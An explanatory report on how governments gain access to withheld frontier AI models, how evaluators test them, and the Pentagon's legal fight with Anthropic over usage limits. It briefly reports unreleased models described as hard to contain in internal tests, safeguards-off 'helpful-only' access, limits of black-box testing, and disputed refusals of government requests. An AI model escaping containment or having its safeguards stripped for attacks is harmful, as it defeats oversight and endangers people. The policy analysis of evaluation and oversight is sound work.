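# Government access to unreleased frontier AI models, and the ties between officials and AI companies

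## Unreleased models and the ways a government can get access to them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most people use these models through a chatbot or a paid programming interface, after the developer has trained, tested and released them. In 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withheld some of their strongest models from the public, some temporarily and others with no release date. Governments, especially the US government, wanted to test these models, use them, and sometimes decide who else could have them. A government's access depends on how much of the model the developer hands over, what the agency wants it for, and which law, if any, requires the developer to cooperate.

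### Why developers hold models back

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it feared misuse. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, the company reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. People can use the ability to find such flaws either to repair software or to break into it, so Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, for defensive work. These figures are Anthropic's own, though it said that OpenBSD's maintainers had confirmed the flaw by patching it.

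Companies may also withhold a model because it fails safety tests, where the concern is what the model does on its own rather than what a customer might ask it to do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had models far stronger than any they had released and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, some of whom described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

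Companies may also have financial reasons to withhold a model. A very large model may cost too much to serve to millions of people, although Anthropic did not give that as its reason for withholding Mythos Preview. A model that speeds up a company's own research may be worth more inside the company than on sale, where competitors can use it too. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that this gives developers a strong incentive to keep their most capable systems for themselves. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is withholding a model out of caution or for advantage, and it may well have both motives.

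Developers withhold models in three ways. One is a limited release, in which the developer picks its customers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations in April, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries, on 2 June. OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security companies. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the model scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, slightly above the 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5.

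A delayed release ends with the public getting the model, or a closely related one, once the developer thinks its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, two months after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described it as the first Mythos-level model for general use, with safeguards against hacking and against questions on sensitive biology. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for such a release. Also on 9 June, Anthropic launched Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

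An internal-only model is in use, but only within the company that built it. Kwon and Casper note that these models often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than any customer gets, including the ability to change experimental code or start training runs. There are also no user reports or press reviews of them, so a government that wants access to one first has to find out that it exists.

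### Levels of access

The simplest form of access, which researchers call black-box access, is to send the model questions through an interface and read its answers. An agency can paste in some of its own code and ask for flaws, or send a few hundred questions about pathogens and count the refusals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. A refusal shows that the safeguards worked that time, but not what the model could have done without them. Black-box testing is also a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in ten thousand tries, a tester who asks a thousand times will miss it about nine times in ten. Testers do better if the developer also lets them read the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, since they can then estimate the chance of a given answer directly.

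Safeguards-off access removes some or all of a model's refusals and filters. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, got this access in 2025 for work on biological misuse. OpenAI supplied "helpful-only" versions of its models, with certain guardrails removed, switched off some protections, and let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. This kind of access lets testers ask for the steps of a dangerous procedure and judge the answer, whereas a member of the public would get a refusal. The amount removed varies; since October 2026, for example, Anthropic has offered qualifying security professionals three tiers of access with reduced blocking.

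Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, still class access to helpful-only models as black-box, because the tester sees only the model's outputs. This accurately describes how much the tester can see, but it is a bad guide to how much harm the tester could do. They note that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack.

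A copy on a classified network runs on computers that the government separates from the public internet and clears for secret material. The ordinary alternative is a commercial service with security approval. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that agencies could use GPT-5.6 through a version of ChatGPT authorised under FedRAMP, the federal approval programme for cloud services. An official can draft a memo in that service but needs a classified network to paste in a secret intelligence report. An analyst on a classified network learns no more about the model's inner workings than any other user does. However, the developer's usual monitoring for misuse may not reach the network, and most outsiders cannot see how the model is used there.

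A model consists of its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and some software. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own machines, copy it, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and keep using it after the developer objects. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, and the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, has suggested such models to agencies as a cheaper option, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. Losing the weights of a withheld model is more serious, because a single theft gives away everything the developer was holding back.

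Testers can inspect a model closely without being given its weights. Charnock and colleagues use "white-box access" to mean the freedom to examine a model's internal activity and to retrain it in custom ways. They point out that testers can do this through an interface, or on the developer's premises, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A visiting tester may therefore see far more of a model than an agency that runs a copy every day.

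The length of access matters as much as its depth. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they find little beyond the obvious problems. Governments do not necessarily get the deepest access. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four private assessors work with source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

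### Four purposes

Suppose an agency gets access to a model that finds software flaws, with the model's safeguards turned off. Its staff could measure how dangerous the model is, look for flaws in the agency's own computers, look for flaws in someone else's, or conclude that certain companies should not have the model. The technical arrangement might be identical in all four cases, including the login and most of the prompts, but a citizen or legislator would want to know quite different things about each.

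The AI Security Institute says it tests models both to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. Any review of this testing needs to check whether the testers had enough time and independence to find problems, and whether anyone outside the agency and the company learns of them.

Using AI to defend the government's own systems is mostly harmless. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave the Defense and Homeland Security departments 180 days to run pilot projects that used AI to find and fix flaws in critical government software, according to the text at GovInfo, the federal publishing service. But if a model finds a flaw in a program that is also used outside the government, the agency can either tell the program's maker or keep the flaw secret to use for spying. The model's output looks the same in both cases.

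Operational use means using the model to do the agency's own work. In June 2026, President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals" (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Operational use raises questions about whom the task affects, which law permits it, and who is accountable for mistakes.

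An agency that decides who else gets a model has power over third parties, who may never learn why they were refused. Executive Order 14409, also of June 2026, set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before a developer gives certain models to other trusted partners. The White House had still not published the framework for this review when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. An agency that controls access needs criteria that it can state and apply evenly, and a refused company needs someone to appeal to, though neither matters much when the agency only runs tests.

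### Legal routes

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It binds a private company only as far as a statute allows, so one order on AI can impose a duty while another can only invite cooperation. Voluntary agreements usually take the form of a memorandum of understanding, which has no legal force. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes this about the best-known American examples. The Defense Production Act of 1950, by contrast, lets the president direct parts of private industry for national defence.

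| Route | What the government gets | Example | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Use of a model on agreed terms | GPT-5.6 for agencies (Kelley) | Either side can refuse the terms |
| Voluntary agreement | Early access for testing | The 2024 memoranda (Jackson) | The company can walk away |
| Executive order | Action by agencies; an invitation to companies | Order 14409 (Congressional Research Service) | A later president can revoke it |
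| Export control | Power to block access by others | The 2026 directive to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Gives the government no use of the model |
| Compulsory production powers | Reports, or priority for government orders | The 2023 reporting duty (GovInfo) | Needs a national-defence ground |
| Statute | Standing duties on developers | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (Kwon and Casper) | Confidential risk summaries, without the underlying test data |

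Bills before Congress in 2026, including H.R. 6356, would require some models to be tested before release. In July, the Congressional Research Service still listed the choice between voluntary engagement and federal requirements as unresolved.

### Access before 2026

The American government first asked companies to act voluntarily. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, made fairly specific commitments to the Biden White House, among them security testing before release. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, complains in the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* that the accord companies signed with President Trump in 2026 lacks the 2023 commitments' detail on tests and transparency reports.

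Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make part of this mandatory. Companies that were developing the largest models, or intended to, had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and how the models had performed in adversarial safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those too. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

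The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* discusses these rules as compelled disclosure. The term is precise, because the reporting duty required companies to provide information but did not require them to let officials use a model or to hand over its weights.

Governments arranged access to unreleased models through agreements with developers. At the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, a group of governments and leading developers backed a role for governments in testing new models before and after release. On 29 August 2024, the US Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda would give NIST's new testing institute access to major models before and after their public release.

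President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. Testing continued under the institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that CAISI had recently worked with both companies to find security problems in their systems. The centre later lost its permanent head and, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, stopped publishing its research. The voluntary arrangement still outlived the binding rule, which lasted less than fifteen months. This is a limited point in favour of voluntary agreements, since this one depended on two companies and a new administration all still wanting it.

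### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

The 2024 memoranda are also a good first case for asking five questions that apply to access of any level, purpose or legal basis.

1. Who authorised the access? The testing institute signed a memorandum with each company. No statute required either company to sign.
2. On what terms? The institute was to receive major new models before and after release. NIST's announcement gives no minimum time for testing and does not specify the depth of access.
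3. What is on public record? NIST announced the agreements and their general aims. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing.
4. Who can review it? NIST named its British counterpart as a partner in giving feedback to the companies. Its announcement mentions no court, inspector or congressional committee with a part in checking the arrangement.
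5. Who gains? The government got an early look at the models. Anthropic and OpenAI got expert advice on safety, and could tell customers that a government laboratory had examined their products, which developers outside the agreements could not.

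## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on contract terms because Anthropic would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. The Pentagon could have switched to another company, and Anthropic offered to help it do so. The Pentagon instead labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. A court in California has since struck down the government-wide ban, while a court in Washington has upheld the Pentagon's own exclusion of Anthropic.

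### The two limits

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her final ruling of 27 August 2026, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Claude Gov is a set of models for national security users. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

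By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the policy, so it would have had to learn of a breach from someone else.

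In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so by then the demand also applied to Anthropic's competitors.

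Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law protects people very little. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which mistakes could be so grave. A better model might remove the objection about weapons, but only Congress or the courts could do much about the surveillance problem.

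A military operation worsened the dispute. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record identify it as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when speaking to a software vendor. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to show what the executive's concern was, or that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

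### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the meeting, and the government did not dispute it in court.

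Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth then posted a directive for his department to make the designation, adding that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies with no part in warfare, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs, complied within days.

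OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Amodei told his staff in an internal memo that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater". The news site The Information published the memo, and Judge Lin describes it. It is weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to, because Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the business. But if the contract did include technical safeguards, the Pentagon was willing to accept some limits from a supplier, at least when they were not prohibitions in the usage policy.

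### How the designation works

Hegseth used two statutes, and most of the later confusion comes from the differences between them.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
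| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems | Pentagon systems and contracts; possibly civilian agencies after a further review |
| Reviewing court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result so far | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Congress passed the older law because it feared suppliers could slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Anthropic was the first American company that the government had publicly designated under such laws, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax.

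Section 3252 lets the secretary skip the usual hearing for a contractor, so as not to warn a secret saboteur. But he must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would be enough, and explain to Congress which measures he considered. Judge Lin found that Hegseth's six notices to congressional committees were identical and discussed no alternatives. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced his decision. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei, wrote the memo.

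The designation requires contractors to remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the prohibition to all defence contracts. A company that had used Claude to write code for a military logistics system would have to switch to another tool for that work, but could keep using Claude for its civilian customers. Hegseth's post, as written, went much further. It barred a company that sold boots to the army from buying a Claude subscription for its accountants. The government conceded in court that no statute supported that part of the post, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

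More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation before the legal questions were settled. One partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. That estimate came from a party to the case, and court orders kept part of the ban from taking full effect.

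### What the Defense Production Act could have compelled

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them ahead of other customers' orders. This power could probably have stopped Anthropic from refusing to supply the Pentagon, but it is much less clear that it could have changed the terms of sale. The Commerce Department's rules for such orders let a supplier decline if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms, or if the order is for something it does not supply.

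Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those regular terms. The Pentagon could have replied that the two limits were only contract clauses, and that deleting them did not require a new product. The Pentagon would have had a weaker argument for demanding changes to Claude itself, because Anthropic trains some refusals into its models, and removing them means training a different model. The Act does not plainly let the government order a company to build something it has never made. No court had to settle these questions, because Hegseth did not carry out the threat.

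### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the newer statute, § 4713, has its own route for appeals. A company excluded under it can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic's other claims went to Judge Lin in California.

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. She rejected the idea that the statute allowed the government to brand an American company a potential adversary in this way, calling it "Orwellian", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department could still lawfully switch to other suppliers.

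In her final ruling in August, she dealt with the technical claims in more detail. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could do neither, because it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and an update means delivering a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government offered no evidence against this and raised only the narrower concern that a new model might contain hidden flaws. It conceded that this is true of any supplier's model, so the only difference in Anthropic's case was that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted the company.

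Judge Lin held that § 3252 covers covert acts, not an open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it the notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires.

### The Washington rulings

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case went on. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So from April the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic, while civilian agencies were free to use it.

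On 25 September a three-judge panel upheld the designation two to one. Much of the case concerned whether the word "manipulate" in the statute implies bad intent. Anthropic argued that it does, because it is listed beside sabotage and malicious functions. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. In his view, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company did so "with noble intentions", RedState reports, but held that its motives did not matter under the statute.

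The majority also had to find that the risk was real. It relied on instances where Claude had refused government users' requests and on the dispute over the overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

This evidence is fairly thin. The refusals that the government kept citing before Judge Lin came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory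 supply updates. Courts usually defer to the executive on national security, and the same record might not have been enough without that deference.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, and that she could not believe Congress had intended this. The ruling has a wide reach, because all the leading AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, which counts as manipulating the product under Katsas's definition. The other companies are protected only by the secretary's judgment that their restrictions pose no danger. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also warns that the government could now use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

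Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The text does support the majority in one respect, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in the earlier law.

### How both rulings can stand

The two decisions are compatible, as the D.C. Circuit said, because they interpret different statutes. A company that is not an adversary under one law can still be a person who manipulates a product under the other. Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon work, and contractors may not use Claude in their defence contracts. The permanent injunction in California still blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott.

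The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Both courts considered the same ultimatum and posts, but one found retaliation and the other found a failed negotiation. They also disagreed about fair procedure: Lin held that the government had to give Anthropic a chance to respond before it acted, while the D.C. Circuit found prompt notice of the exclusion and an opportunity to contest it sufficient.

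On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among the request's supporters (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

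Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision at that point.

### A security risk and a necessity

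Amodei called Hegseth's two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. Judge Lin agreed, and took the threat to use the Defense Production Act as a sign that the Pentagon did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

Whether the Pentagon's two threats contradicted each other depends on what it feared. If it feared that Claude would be unavailable when needed, both threats made sense, because forcing Anthropic to supply Claude and finding another supplier would each address that problem. But compelling the company to supply more of Claude would have been absurd if the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would plant hidden flaws in it. In his memo, Michael made the second kind of accusation, describing Claude as a black box controlled by "a hostile party", possibly with backdoors.

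The Pentagon's later behaviour fits the fear of losing access much better. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". According to press accounts that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's withheld model Mythos in April, and civilian agencies were preparing to use it too.

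The military also kept using Claude. Hegseth's post required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months, and the 180-day removal period ran until 1 September. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the changeover. In its first motion to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring it to supply Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it. When Lin ruled in late August, she still described Anthropic's tools as "currently in use". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed using AI in the conflict, but this does not prove that the tools included Claude.

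Neither Trump nor Hegseth claimed in his post to change the usage policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted, so on paper the military apparently kept using Claude under the two limits it had called intolerable. An ordinary explanation is that replacing software in classified systems takes months. But six more months of use is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's declaration that an urgent national security interest required immediate action.

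### The Pentagon's case against supplier limits

The Pentagon's better argument, which does not depend on a risk of sabotage, is that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to use force within the law, and that a company selling them a tool should have no say. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April ruling that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier staying in a critical system while keeping control over some of its lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be certain what the system will do.

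In a declaration written during the lawsuit, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. If that is accurate, it is a serious problem, because an officer under attack cannot wait for a vendor to answer a call. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

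The Pentagon also denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. If so, the two limits would have restricted the military little, and the argument was about who gets to decide. Parnell's statement also supports a criticism of Anthropic, that it risked its government business to prohibit things its customer said it did not want to do. Amodei would answer that a spokesman's assurance is not binding, and that the law permits much of what most people would call mass surveillance.

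This gives the Pentagon a good reason not to buy Claude. It is a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in routine work where neither limit could apply, and it does not explain a ban at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

### Evidence of retaliation

The government has consistently said that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted this, mainly because of the order of events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's observation that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a $200 million contract even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the negotiations continued. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic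 finally refused the term. Katsas conceded that Hegseth's post was full of insults, but he read it as a complaint about access to Claude.

Judge Lin instead started from the fact that the two limits had been in place for two years and nobody at the Pentagon had called them a security risk. The idea of a supply-chain risk first appeared in the record after the dispute reached the press. Michael's memo then listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The memo is the most damaging evidence because it is an official's written justification for the designation and can't be dismissed as a heated remark on social media.

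The courts also applied somewhat different tests. Lin asked whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, then required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without that motive, which in her view it could not do. The government had said in its filings that it would have worried about hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. That is hard to reconcile with an ultimatum that Anthropic could supposedly have met by signing. The D.C. Circuit majority looked for a causal connection between the speech and the exclusion and found none.

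Trump and Hegseth were clearly hostile to Anthropic in their posts. Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of arrogance, betrayal and "corporate virtue-signaling". Amodei believed that the decision was political, and told his staff in a memo that the company was suffering for not supporting Trump and for favouring regulation. But he was not a neutral witness, and his memo adds little to what the two officials had already said in public.

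It is harder to tell how much difference the hostility made. Anthropic would probably have lost its Pentagon business anyway, because Hegseth had required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract since January. No other supplier is known to have refused the clause quietly, so there is no case that shows whether the Pentagon would have dropped such a company without the designation. The evidence of retaliation is strongest for the government-wide ban, which the D.C. Circuit did not review. Trump's order led even the housing finance regulator to drop Claude, though its work has nothing to do with autonomous weapons or battlefield reliability.

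## Federal agencies and Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

Other officials remained interested in Anthropic's products despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon. On 7 April 2026, twelve days after Judge Lin first blocked the government-wide ban, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Within ten days, the Treasury Department was asking for the model, the White House budget office had written to Cabinet departments about it, and President Trump's chief of staff had met Amodei. Most accounts of these weeks come from anonymous sources, and the evidence is much stronger for some agencies than for others.

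### What Anthropic withheld, and who got it

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to strong general skills in coding and reasoning. Besides the OpenBSD flaw, the company said, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The company also said the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to let someone with an ordinary user account take over the whole machine. The Linux example is more alarming because a single flaw is often of little use to an attacker, and combining several used to require an expert.

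Anthropic hoped to eventually sell other models of the same class, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards first on a weaker model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic's technical description of Mythos Preview ran to 244 pages and was the company's first for a model that it did not sell commercially.

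Project Glasswing, the programme for sharing the model, began with about 50 organisations by press count, a figure Anthropic later confirmed. The company named its eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase. It did not name the 40 or so others, and its only stated criterion for choosing them was that they build or maintain critical software. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply through an existing programme. In its announcement, Anthropic described no way for a bank or a federal agency to apply, and did not explain why JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners.

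Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, an average of about $2 million for each of the first 50 organisations. After that, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) they fed into the model and $125 for every million it produced. The security programme, Glasswing, could therefore also win Anthropic some very large customers.

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab complained to Fortune (2026) that everyone now depended on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public". Some open-source developers argued that Anthropic should release the model so that every defender could use it. Anthropic partly conceded Iwry's point by suggesting that an independent body might eventually be better suited to do the work.

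### Briefings before the announcement

Officials knew about the model before the public did. In late March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune put the first warnings, which came at about the time the company was suing the Pentagon, at least a month before 10 April. A company official said that the briefings covered attack and defence, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI*. Anthropic's announcement also mentioned discussions with US officials, so the briefings are not in doubt, but the details come from the company or from unnamed people.

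About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives on a call about AI security. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, lists Amodei and the heads of Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike as participants. Four of those companies were later named as Glasswing partners, counting Alphabet through its subsidiary Google. The timing suggests that Vance and Bessent did not help to choose them, because Anthropic said on 7 April that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

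On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest banks to a meeting at the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) relies on unnamed people for its account of the meeting, some of whom took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the financial system and unrelated to the Pentagon dispute. According to the later Bloomberg report, Bessent and Powell urged the bankers to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. Only Anthropic could supply Mythos, and most of the bankers at the meeting could not simply buy it.

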